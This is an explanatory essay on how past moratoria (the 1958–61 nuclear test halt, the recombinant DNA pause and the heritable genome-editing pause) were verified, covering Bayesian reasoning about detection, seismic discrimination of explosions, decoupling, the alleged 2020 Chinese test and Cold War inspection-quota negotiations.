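# What past moratoria on dangerous experiments teach about proving that something did not happen

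## What does it take to show that something did not happen?

A moratorium is a declared, temporary stop to an activity. Governments and scientists have used moratoria to try to halt dangerous experiments when they had no binding treaty. This section compares three cases: the pause in nuclear weapons tests from 1958 to 1961, the pause in certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974–75, and the effort since 2015 to hold back the editing of heritable human genomes. In each case, anyone checking whether the pause was holding had to establish that something had not happened in places they could not fully see. A halt to large AI training runs, the computations that produce or substantially improve AI models, would raise the same difficulty.

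### The three pauses

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom were the only nuclear powers. That August, according to *Nuclear Test Bans*, a National Academies history of the negotiations, President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for one year if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union replied that it would not test for as long as the West did not. Eisenhower extended the halt to the end of 1959 and then formally ended it, promising only to give notice before any new test. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day.

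The second pause began in July 1974, when a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA spliced together from different organisms, until someone had assessed the hazards. No law enforced the request, which relied on the researchers' word. The pause ended in 1975 with an agreement that most of the work could go ahead under safety rules.

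Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to try this in patients before the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed to it. They had no authority over clinics and set no end date. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited.

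### Some terms

A treaty legally binds its parties and usually sets out how they may leave. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was ratified, had unlimited duration and contained a withdrawal clause. The 1958 halt consisted of public statements, and another public statement was enough to end it. The word "moratorium" can also mislead. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the American bioethics commission that considered human cloning, Cook-Deegan treats the recombinant DNA pause as the classic true moratorium because the scientists stopped while they worked out safe practices. He says that in other cases people use the word for "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

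Expiry means any end to a pause: a date arrives, a condition is met, permanent rules take over, or a party announces that it is leaving. Defection means doing what the pause forbids, secretly or openly, while it is still in force. So disputes about who defected are often about whether the pause had already expired.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping their promises. It starts from signatures, the physical or documentary traces that a forbidden activity leaves and that an outsider could observe. A state can look for them through national technical means, its own remote sensors and intelligence, which need nobody's permission, or through on-site inspection, a visit by outsiders to the place itself. *Verification*, the opening chapter of a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the steps that follow.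 Specialists process and analyse the data and try to identify the event behind them. At any point up to identification, the suspected violation may turn out to be a false alarm, an innocent event that looks like a violation. Officials then decide how much the event matters, and governments decide what to do about it. Political judgement plays a larger part at each stage, and people who agree on the readings may still disagree about what they mean.

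### How much silence is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has broken the pause. It watches for a year and sees nothing. How far its suspicion should fall depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that it would have noticed a violation and recognised it as such if one had occurred. A quiet year is reassuring if the government has good instruments, but if it has none, its estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

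Call the prior suspicion *p* and the detection probability *d*, and leave false alarms aside for the moment. Silence can come about in two ways. Either the rival cheated and nobody noticed, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or the rival kept its word, which has probability 1 − *p*. The suspicion left after silence is the share of undetected cheating in the total:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

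In 1,000 cases like this one, the rival would cheat in 100 and behave in 900. If *d* is 80 per cent, the government detects 80 of the violations and misses 20. It therefore finds nothing in 920 cases, and 20 of those, or about 2 per cent, involve an undetected violation. If *d* is only 30 per cent, it misses 70 violations and finds nothing in 970 cases, so about 7 per cent of those involve an undetected violation. In that case, a year of watching has lowered the probability of cheating only from 10 per cent to about 7.

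The result also depends on how suspicious a government was to begin with. If its suspicion started at 50 per cent, it would still be about 17 per cent after silence with *d* at 80 per cent. Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same empty record and end up with very different levels of worry. Specialists do similar calculations for real agreements. *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues, 2024) presents a Bayesian framework for quantifying how confident an inspecting party can be in its counts of weapons and other treaty items.

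On these assumptions, silence cannot raise suspicion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* recalls a hearing in February 1942 at which Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, discussed the lack of any sabotage by Japanese Americans. Warren called it "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested to him that the sabotage was being saved for later. That would follow only if a population of plotters were more likely to commit no sabotage than a population of loyal citizens. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* quotes a similar argument from the Cold War, a so-called theorem from American sceptics of arms control: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is true of every watcher and every rival, whatever the value of *d*, so it is not evidence about the Soviet Union.

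A cheat who must run several tests is more likely to be caught than one who needs a single test, provided the chances of discovery are independent. If each of five tests has a 30 per cent chance of discovery, all five go unseen only 17 per cent of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). Finding nothing would then lower a prior suspicion of 10 per cent to just under 2 per cent, about as far as a single look with *d* at 80 per cent would. But if the first test stayed hidden because the cheat had found a real blind spot, the next four will probably stay hidden too, and finding nothing five times is little more evidence than finding nothing once.

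A cheat can also break one large act into many small ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes enough material for a bomb at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up to the same total. Splitting helps the cheat very little if the risk of detection falls only in proportion to the size of the act. An act with a 30 per cent risk, split into ten steps at 3 per cent each, still carries a combined risk of 26 per cent. If each step carries a risk of only 1 per cent, the combined risk falls below 10 per cent. The IAEA therefore draws up a balance of the material over a whole period, so that losses too small to notice individually can show up in the total.

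Innocent events that look like violations make alarms weaker evidence of cheating. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and *d* is 80 per cent, but innocent events also set off an alarm in 30 per cent of the years when nobody cheats. After an alarm, the chance that there was a violation is only about 23 per cent. After silence, it falls to about 3 per cent, so silence is still good evidence that nobody cheated. The problem is worse where look-alikes are very common. If a region has 1,000 suspicious tremors a year and analysts correctly clear 99 per cent of the innocent ones, about ten innocent tremors remain on the list every year, whether or not anybody has tested a bomb.

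Demanding stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but also lets more real violations through. SIPRI regards this trade-off as unavoidable. In the earlier example, a watcher who tightens the criteria until false alarms are rare may reduce *d* from 80 per cent to 30, making the absence of an alarm much weaker evidence that no violation occurred.

In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) used a simple model to argue that a verification scheme can produce more ambiguous evidence and still be better at both deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. For example, a camera that catches 30 per cent of violations beyond doubt, and otherwise shows an empty room, never produces ambiguous evidence. Adding a microphone that picks up faint sounds from most violations and from some innocent work would make the evidence more ambiguous, but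 it would also make cheating harder to hide.

The value of *d* depends as much on the cheat as on the instruments, because the cheat can choose the method that is hardest to detect. For underground nuclear tests the classic choice is decoupling, which means muffling the explosion by firing it in a large cavity. Decoupling is still a concern. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground. The Straits Times reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) that the Energy Department meant the experiment to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with muffled tests that China allegedly conducts in secret.

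A cautious watcher therefore uses the detection probability for the best concealment the rival could manage. If a network would catch 80 per cent of ordinary tests and 30 per cent of muffled ones, the suspicion remaining after silence should be 7 per cent, not 2. That may be too high, because good concealment takes money and skill and may restrict what the cheat can do. If only half of potential cheats could conceal a test that well, *d* averages 55 per cent and the remaining suspicion is about 5 per cent. But someone has to estimate that share, because seismographs can't measure it.

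### Any violation, a significant one, and a warning in time

People who disagree about whether a pause is verifiable are often asking different questions. Some want to know whether any violation occurred, others whether a violation large enough to matter could have gone undetected, and others whether monitors would detect a violation soon enough to respond. The same monitoring system can work well for one of these purposes and badly for another. Suppose a system has a 30 per cent chance of catching one small test and a 95 per cent chance of catching a programme of large ones, and the prior probability of each is 10 per cent. If the system detects nothing, the probability of a small test is still about 7 per cent, while the probability of a large programme falls to about half of one per cent.

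American policy in the 1970s was based on this difference. According to SIPRI, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they would detect militarily significant Soviet cheating in time to respond effectively. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, described the result as a double bind: cheating small enough to go undetected would not be worth the political risk, and cheating big enough to shift the military balance would be detected in time.

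Critics replied that small breaches matter because they reveal whether the other side can be trusted, and because tolerating them invites larger ones. This argument has some merit, but catching every minor breach requires more sensitive monitoring, which produces more false alarms. A looser standard can also be hard to defend. One proposal for ending the production of bomb material considered a monitoring system adequate if it could reliably detect secret production above a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That amount was small compared with the arsenals of the time, but SIPRI estimated that it was enough for at least 1,000 weapons a year. Brown remarked that a president who defended such a figure would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times.

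The double bind also depends on small violations doing little harm. That was a reasonable assumption for superpowers with thousands of warheads. It fails for heritable genome editing, where the pause was meant to prevent even one pregnancy. It is doubtful for recombinant DNA, where the fear was that a single experiment might produce a dangerous organism.

The IAEA's inspection goals have a quantity component and a timeliness component. The quantity is roughly the amount that could be made into a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The timing depends on how long it would take to turn the material into weapon parts, which the agency estimates at seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel. Even a perfectly accurate monthly check would therefore come too late for the metal, though roughly in time for the fuel.

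"In time to respond" also assumes that there will be a response. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects to gain more from evasion than to lose from its consequences. If undetected cheating brings a gain *G* and detected cheating a loss *L*, a violator gains on average from cheating whenever (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*, where *d* is the probability of detection. With *d* at 80 per cent, a loss a little over a quarter of the gain is enough to deter. With *d* at 30 per cent, the loss has to be more than 2.3 times the gain. These figures indicate only the direction of the relationship, because nobody has a reliable way of measuring *G* or *L*, and SIPRI thought that game theory's simplifying assumptions made it hopeless for real verification problems. Forty years later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting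 Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still called Iklé's question the fundamental one about compliance.

### How much doubt is tolerable

Monitoring cannot bring the remaining suspicion to zero unless *d* is exactly 100 per cent, and it never is. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article in *Science*, examined extensive networks of seismic stations inside the monitored country and concluded that even these could not be guaranteed to identify every underground explosion. The IAEA concedes that it cannot give absolute assurance. Its most favourable conclusion about a state, that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use, rests on a broad evaluation that has found no indication to the contrary. Inferring this from a lack of contrary evidence is sensible, provided that the agency has looked hard enough.

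Technical work can estimate the probability of detecting a violation, but it cannot settle how high that probability should be. SIPRI contrasts a watcher who insists on 90 per cent with one who thinks 30 per cent would deter any sensible cheat, and finds "no objective answer" to the choice between them. The choice depends on how hostile the parties are, what an undetected violation would cost, how easily the injured side could recover, and what the agreement is worth. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on underground tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a government's judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from seismology.

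A senator once told Harold Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband came home and said he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied, "I suppose it would depend upon the alternative offered." SIPRI notes that in arms control, the alternative to a working consensus on what counts as adequate is no arms control.

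## What would a secret nuclear test have given away?

The amount of doubt a test ban would leave depended first on what detectable signs a nuclear explosion produces. On 1 July 1958, four months before the moratorium began, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to identify those signs. The Conference of Experts closed on 21 August with an agreed list of them and a design for a worldwide monitoring network. Its members were supposed to leave politics aside, but Scoville recounts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that in the first two days the Soviet delegates tried to get the West to promise that testing would end if the conference succeeded. The West refused, but Eisenhower offered his one-year halt the day after the conference closed.

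### In the air, at sea and in space

A bomb that explodes in the open air produces a pressure wave, a radio pulse and a cloud of radioactive debris. The experts agreed that enough listening posts could locate a one-kiloton explosion by its sound up to an altitude of 30 kilometres, perhaps 50, but meteors and volcanic eruptions can make similar sounds. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.) The radio pulse, which comes from the bomb's gamma radiation, has great range and accuracy, but beyond about 1,000 kilometres it is hard to tell from lightning. Western delegates also warned that a tester could suppress the pulse by shielding the bomb. One of them mentioned an explosion where this had worked, but admitted under questioning that the bomb had been 75 feet underground.

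Debris is better evidence because it shows that the explosion was nuclear, but it arrives slowly. Ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart would detect fallout from a one-kiloton explosion 5 to 20 days later and could give only a rough time and place. An aircraft that knew where to look could collect a sample within two to five days. Sound and radio signals would therefore be used to locate a suspicious event, so that debris could be collected to identify it. This method also works better the longer a halt in testing lasts, presumably because fallout from earlier tests fades. For several weeks the Soviet delegation resisted any use of aircraft, which it seems to have regarded as a cover for spying. It then agreed that a country's own planes could carry foreign observers over its territory along predetermined routes.

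Tests at sea were easier to detect. Water carries sound so well that instruments can pick up even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away. For a test in a lake with no link to the ocean, a watcher would have to rely on ground shaking instead.

The experts had only theory to go on for explosions higher than 30 to 50 kilometres. Satellites could monitor for gamma rays and neutrons, observers on the ground could watch for the flash if the sky was clear, and radio instruments could monitor the upper atmosphere for extra ionisation. But a tester might shield the gamma rays and neutrons, and an unknown number of natural events might cause similar ionisation. A drafting session on the subject, which should have taken a few minutes, ran from ten in the morning until after eight at night without agreement. In the end the conference recommended no detection method for high altitudes.

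### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Underground, nearly all of these signatures disappear. If the bomb is deep enough, the rock traps the debris and only seismic waves get out. These waves are easier to detect than to identify as a bomb's. At the time of the conference, the only underground test to have contained all its debris was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion that the United States set off in Nevada on 19 September 1957. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves of comparable size, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical side of the negotiations.

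In 1958 the experts accepted one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, should first move the ground upward at every station it reaches. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, squeezing the surrounding rock in some directions and stretching it in others, so at some stations the ground moves down first. One clear downward first movement is enough to rule out an explosion. Upward first movements at every station are weaker evidence of an explosion, because the ground may have moved down first where there was no station, or where the station was too noisy to show it.

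The size of the network depended on the experts' requirement for a clear first movement at five stations or more. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. Yevgeni Federov, who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110, with help from existing seismic stations. The West objected that anyone running an existing station could make an explosion look like an earthquake by swapping a few wires. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then proposed a system designed for five kilotons instead of one, and both sides agreed to recommend it.

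Penney's system would have 160 to 170 posts on land, about 60 of them on islands, and about ten ships. The posts would be no more than 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake-prone areas, and 15 to 20 of them would be on Soviet soil. Each post would have an array of about ten seismometers, equipment for detecting the other signatures, and some 30 specialists. The experts expected this system to identify 90 per cent of five-kiloton events but only a small percentage of one-kiloton events.

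That left the other tenth. Estimates of how many earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a test of five kilotons or more ranged from 20, the Soviet figure, to 100, the American one. Inspectors would have to visit those places, and even a visit might not show whether a test had taken place. They would search for recent tunnels, excavations or abandoned instruments, and as a last resort they might have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The number of visits, and who could order them, became the central dispute in the treaty negotiations.

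Scoville left the conference thinking that the Soviet Union did not then intend to test in secret. Its delegates had pressed for a network that could detect tests as small as one kiloton, which a country planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. He expected Moscow to abandon a moratorium openly rather than risk being caught breaking it. His assessment was a reason to start with a lower suspicion, *p*, but it did not raise the detection probability, *d*.

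### Two more explosions

All the estimates for underground tests relied heavily on the Rainier test, and even the facts about Rainier were in dispute. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that nobody had detected the explosion more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it changed the distance to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. But that recording shows numerous signals of similar size over 24 hours, so a watcher who did not already know the time of the explosion would have had no reason to pick out that one.

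In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States fired eight more underground shots in Nevada in a series called Hardtack II. Only Blanca, at 19 kilotons, and Logan, at 5, produced usable seismic data. On 5 January 1959 James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyen Tsarapkin, that the new data were discouraging. The Americans now believed they had overestimated Rainier's seismic magnitude, which should have been 4.06 instead of 4.25. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so if a bomb shakes the ground less, more earthquakes can be mistaken for it. Background noise also obscured the first movement more than the experts had assumed. By the new estimates, there were perhaps ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes that could be mistaken for a bomb as before, and the Geneva system would reach 90 per cent identification only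 at about 20 kilotons.

Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, soon testified to Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

The Soviet delegates refused to look at the Hardtack data because the seismometers were not the type specified at Geneva. This objection was weak, since the American instruments had done better than the specified ones in a comparison. Later in 1959 the delegates found stronger arguments. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Blanca and Logan were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. Some of the readings came from the "shadow zone", a band roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the source where the structure of the Earth's mantle spreads the waves out and makes any event look smaller. Including those readings lowered the average magnitude.

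Romney's numbers were badly wrong. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists had learned that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion. Romney had put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above at 20,000 a year worldwide, where the modern figure is about 7,500. He had also underestimated how small an event a good network could detect. His formula for converting yield into magnitude gave magnitudes that were too low. It equated magnitude 4.75 with about 19 kilotons, but the true figure is about 10 kilotons at the Nevada site and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, in East Kazakhstan. The sites differ because the rock around the bomb and the path the waves take both affect the signal. Two shots in Nevada could not have revealed that. But American officials had to decide what to do in 1959, when all the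 uncertainty seemed to them to point towards more false alarms.

The White House responded with a panel under Lloyd Berkner, which reported in March 1959. The panel thought better equipment could solve most of the problem. Arrays of 100 seismometers instead of 10 would show the first movement much more clearly, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events. The panel asked for about $18 million a year for research and new instruments, when pure seismology in the United States was receiving about $0.7 million. The government provided the money, part of which paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismographs that later helped to establish the theory of plate tectonics.

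### The big hole

The early estimates were for explosions that the tester did nothing to hide. Early in 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, considered what would happen if the tester did try to hide one. When a bomb explodes in close contact with rock, it melts and crushes the nearest rock and permanently pushes the rock beyond it outward, which sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb sits in the middle of a large cavity instead, the hot gas expands and its pressure spreads over the whole wall. In a large enough cavity the pressure stays below what the rock can bear, so the wall gives slightly and springs back, and much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300, though Berkner's panel thought a factor of ten more likely.

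Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban, joined Latter in presenting the theory to the Soviet side in late 1959. Bethe later wrote that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They asked why a country serious about an agreement would spend money on ways to cheat on it. After several meetings they accepted that the theory was sound but said nobody had shown that it worked in practice.

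Setting off an explosion in a cavity did muffle its signal, though less than Latter had calculated. The British fired small charges of TNT in cavities in 1959, and the Americans followed in 1960 with Cowboy, a larger series of chemical explosions. Both supported the theory, but Cowboy suggested that the signal would shrink by a factor of less than 300. The nuclear trial came after the moratorium. In 1964 the United States exploded Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device, in close contact with the salt of a dome in Mississippi. Two years later it fired Sterling, of about 380 tonnes, in the cavity that Salmon had left, which reduced the signal by a factor of about 70. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that a 2012 study by the National Academies gave 70, from a shot in a salt dome, as the largest reduction on record. The same study put the likely reduction in hard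 rock at only 20 to 40.

Making the hole is the difficult part. The pressure depends on energy per unit of volume, so ten times the yield needs ten times the space. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives a radius of about 20 metres for one kiloton, which means removing about 33,000 cubic metres of rock or salt. At the same ratio, 20 kilotons would need a radius of 54 metres and about 670,000 cubic metres. The shape also matters. In experiments with chemical explosives, a long chamber like a tunnel weakened the signal by a factor of only five to ten. Radioactive gas may also seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test, which is one reason to prefer salt. American engineers, who had no need for secrecy, originally planned to dig a cavity for a 100-ton shot and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more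 than that and had not started digging.

So a country could cheat by decoupling, but mainly on small tests. A one-kiloton test in a good cavity in hard rock looks like a test of 25 to 50 tonnes.

### What the watchers had

Nobody built the Geneva network, so throughout the moratorium each side depended on national technical means, which for underground tests meant seismographs outside the other side's territory. At the conference, Western delegates had estimated that existing seismic stations could detect and identify 5 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, 50 per cent of those at five kilotons or more, and 90 per cent of those at 20 kilotons or more.

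These figures can serve as rough values of *d*. Suppose a government initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that its rival had carried out one underground test. If it detected nothing, that estimate should have fallen to about 1 per cent for a suspected 20-kiloton test and about 5 per cent for a five-kiloton test. For a one-kiloton test it should have fallen only to 9.5 per cent, so the government would have learned almost nothing by listening. Decoupling would lower *d* further. Each side could be far more confident about tests in the atmosphere, because it could check for sound and debris.

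Seismic instruments improved during the moratorium, but they were better at detecting explosions than at identifying them. In 1960 a new array at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, seemed able to detect a one-kiloton explosion from more than 2,000 miles away, but it could not reliably identify anything below about five kilotons. Two tests in late 1961, after the moratorium had ended, showed the same gap. On 11 October the Soviet Union set off its first underground nuclear explosion, and seven stations outside the country recorded it. At least one seismologist apparently recognised it as a nuclear test. Yet when the Atomic Energy Commission announced another Soviet underground explosion in February 1962, the press widely called that one the first, and the mistake lasted until the 1980s. In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a three-kiloton device, in a salt formation in New Mexico. Stations as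 far away as Japan and Sweden recorded it, but analysts calculated from the seismic data that it was about 130 kilometres deep, when it was actually about 350 metres down. Under rules the Soviet Union had proposed for choosing which events to inspect, Gnome would have counted as an earthquake.

The first movement of the P-wave proved a poor guide because the wave often grows gradually out of the background noise, so seismologists compared different kinds of wave instead. In an earthquake, a fault slips over a wide area and shears the rock sideways, which sends strong, slow waves along the Earth's surface. An explosion is brief and confined to a small area, and its surface waves are much weaker. In 1963, American seismologists compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Among events with regional waves of the same size, most earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than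 the largest from any explosion.

By the late 1960s seismologists could tell bombs from earthquakes worldwide down to about magnitude 4.5. They could rule out 90 per cent of events as too deep or too far out to sea to be bombs, and they used surface waves to identify the rest. That would have been roughly enough for the magnitude 4.75 limit that the United States had proposed in 1960, although Richards and Zavales note that the network needed more stations to cover Eurasia. They also estimate that the Geneva system, which governments had turned down because they doubted it would work, would have worked down to about magnitude 3.

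### A tremor near Lop Nur

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring body already runs 307 of 337 planned facilities (CTBTO, 2026). These detect seismic waves and sound in air and water, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network can identify a test of about 500 tonnes or more anywhere in the world, a tenth of the yield for which the experts designed their system in 1958. Near known test sites it may identify much smaller tests, because analysts can compare a faint new signal with recordings of old explosions from the same place.

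On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. The United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. At first the record seemed to contain no trace of a test. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, found no sign of one near the Chinese site in public seismic data, according to Michigan Public (2026), and the CTBTO had seen no evidence of one either.

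Then, on 17 February, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the event's time as 9:18 GMT and its magnitude as 2.75. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded the signal from about 450 miles away. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion". Using the time he gave, the CTBTO found two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its estimated positions for them are about 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion, although the locations of events this faint are very uncertain. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the organisation said that it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

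NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found the signal too. The P-waves were strong compared with the slower shear waves, as they tend to be after an explosion. But a small earthquake can look the same from one station, and nobody had good data from more than one. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. By contrast, stations in several parts of the world recorded a magnitude 4.8 event near the site in February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) uses those recordings to show that the event's waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past tests.

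The strength of the 2020 signal as evidence also depends on how the Americans found it. Kitov reprocessed the network's data for a wide area around the test site with a more sensitive method and found 30 events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst has reviewed these automatic detections, and their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry. In a region this busy, anyone who searches the records for a suspicious tremor will eventually find one. A matching signal is much stronger evidence if the United States already had reason to suspect that date before finding it. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had other intelligence.

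Even if it was a test, nobody outside China can tell how large it was. Ben Dando of NORSAR put the yield at perhaps tens of tonnes if the bomb was in close contact with the rock, and at hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton if it was in a large cavity. The yield affects what China could have learned. According to the National Academies study, tests below 100 tonnes are useful for checking a weapon's safety and developing simple low-yield devices, while tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton can help to develop better designs.

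Other remote evidence has not settled the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive for or against the allegation. China calls the charge groundless and says the United States wants a pretext to resume its own tests. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site, the Star Tribune reports. No decisive new data have come out since February, but the American wording has become firmer. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), announcing its underground experiment in Nevada, wrote that the United States had "determined" that China carried out the test. For the Nevada experiment, researchers added radioactive tracers to the explosives and set out samplers to catch them, along with seismometers and other sensors.

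The treaty would allow an on-site inspection in a case like this, but only once it is in force. In the meantime, the two governments have held quiet, direct talks about China's growing arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). By October, the Trump administration was pressing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

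## Why could the two sides not agree on inspections?

From 1959 to 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many tremors a year inspectors could visit to find out whether a nuclear test had caused them. They narrowed the gap until the United States wanted seven visits and the Soviet Union would allow two or three, but they never agreed on a number.

### What a visit involved

On 13 March 1963 Charles Stelle, the American delegate in Geneva, explained what his government meant by an inspection. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963), the country requesting an inspection would first submit recordings from at least four seismic stations to show where the seismic event had occurred. Agreed rules would exclude events deeper than 60 kilometres and the aftershocks of some large earthquakes.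 The inspecting side could then inspect any remaining event until it had used up its quota.

A team of 20 to 28 people would search an elliptical area of 500 square kilometres, at most 30 kilometres long. Fourteen members would come from the rival nuclear side, and the rest from countries outside both alliances. They could fly low over the area, search it on the ground and below the surface, and drill if their leader gave notice within five weeks.

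The size of the area to be inspected depended on the seismographs, because analysts could locate an event less precisely with fewer stations near it. In January 1963 the Americans had thought they might need 700 to 800 square kilometres. The Soviet Union had once proposed 200. Richards and Zavales note that an area of 200 square kilometres around the estimated position of the American Gnome explosion of 1961 would not have contained the actual site.

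An inspection team that found no tunnel or radioactive rock would have proved little, because it might have searched the wrong valley. Harold Brown, then a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that an inspection had only a "very small" chance of success. The 1996 test-ban treaty allows much larger inspections. EARTH Magazine's *On-site inspections* describes a 2014 exercise in Jordan in which inspectors spent five weeks searching 1,000 square kilometres for a mock explosion site. The exercise involved more than 200 people and 150 tons of equipment.

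### From every event to seven

In 1958 the West wanted to inspect every event that remained unidentified. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the powers agree on a yearly number of inspections in advance, so that nobody would need to vote. He thought "no large number would be necessary", since the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect".

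Declassified papers in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) show how the proposed number of inspections changed. In June 1959 American officials discussed 100 a year. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought that too few, because it would cover every event above five kilotons but only about 5 per cent of smaller ones. By 1960 the American figure was 20, and that July the Soviet Union offered three. In 1961 the Americans said they might accept as few as 12, but the Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November. A year later the American figure was 8 to 10.

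In December 1962 Khrushchev returned to his offer of two or three inspections, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four might be enough. Dean denied it. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten. The United States soon lowered its demand to seven, and Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five.

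The Americans had originally justified 20 inspections a year as a fifth of the roughly 100 unidentified events they expected annually above magnitude 4.75, the threshold they were then proposing for the ban. (Richards and Zavales give the share as 30 per cent.) Better data then reduced the estimate to between 10 and 15 events. A fifth of that is two or three, which is what Moscow was offering. But the United States had meanwhile dropped the threshold and wanted to ban tests of every size, so smaller tremors counted too. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, put the total at about 60 in February 1963, and a fifth of 60 is 12. The same rule could therefore justify either the Soviet figure or one well above the American figure of seven.

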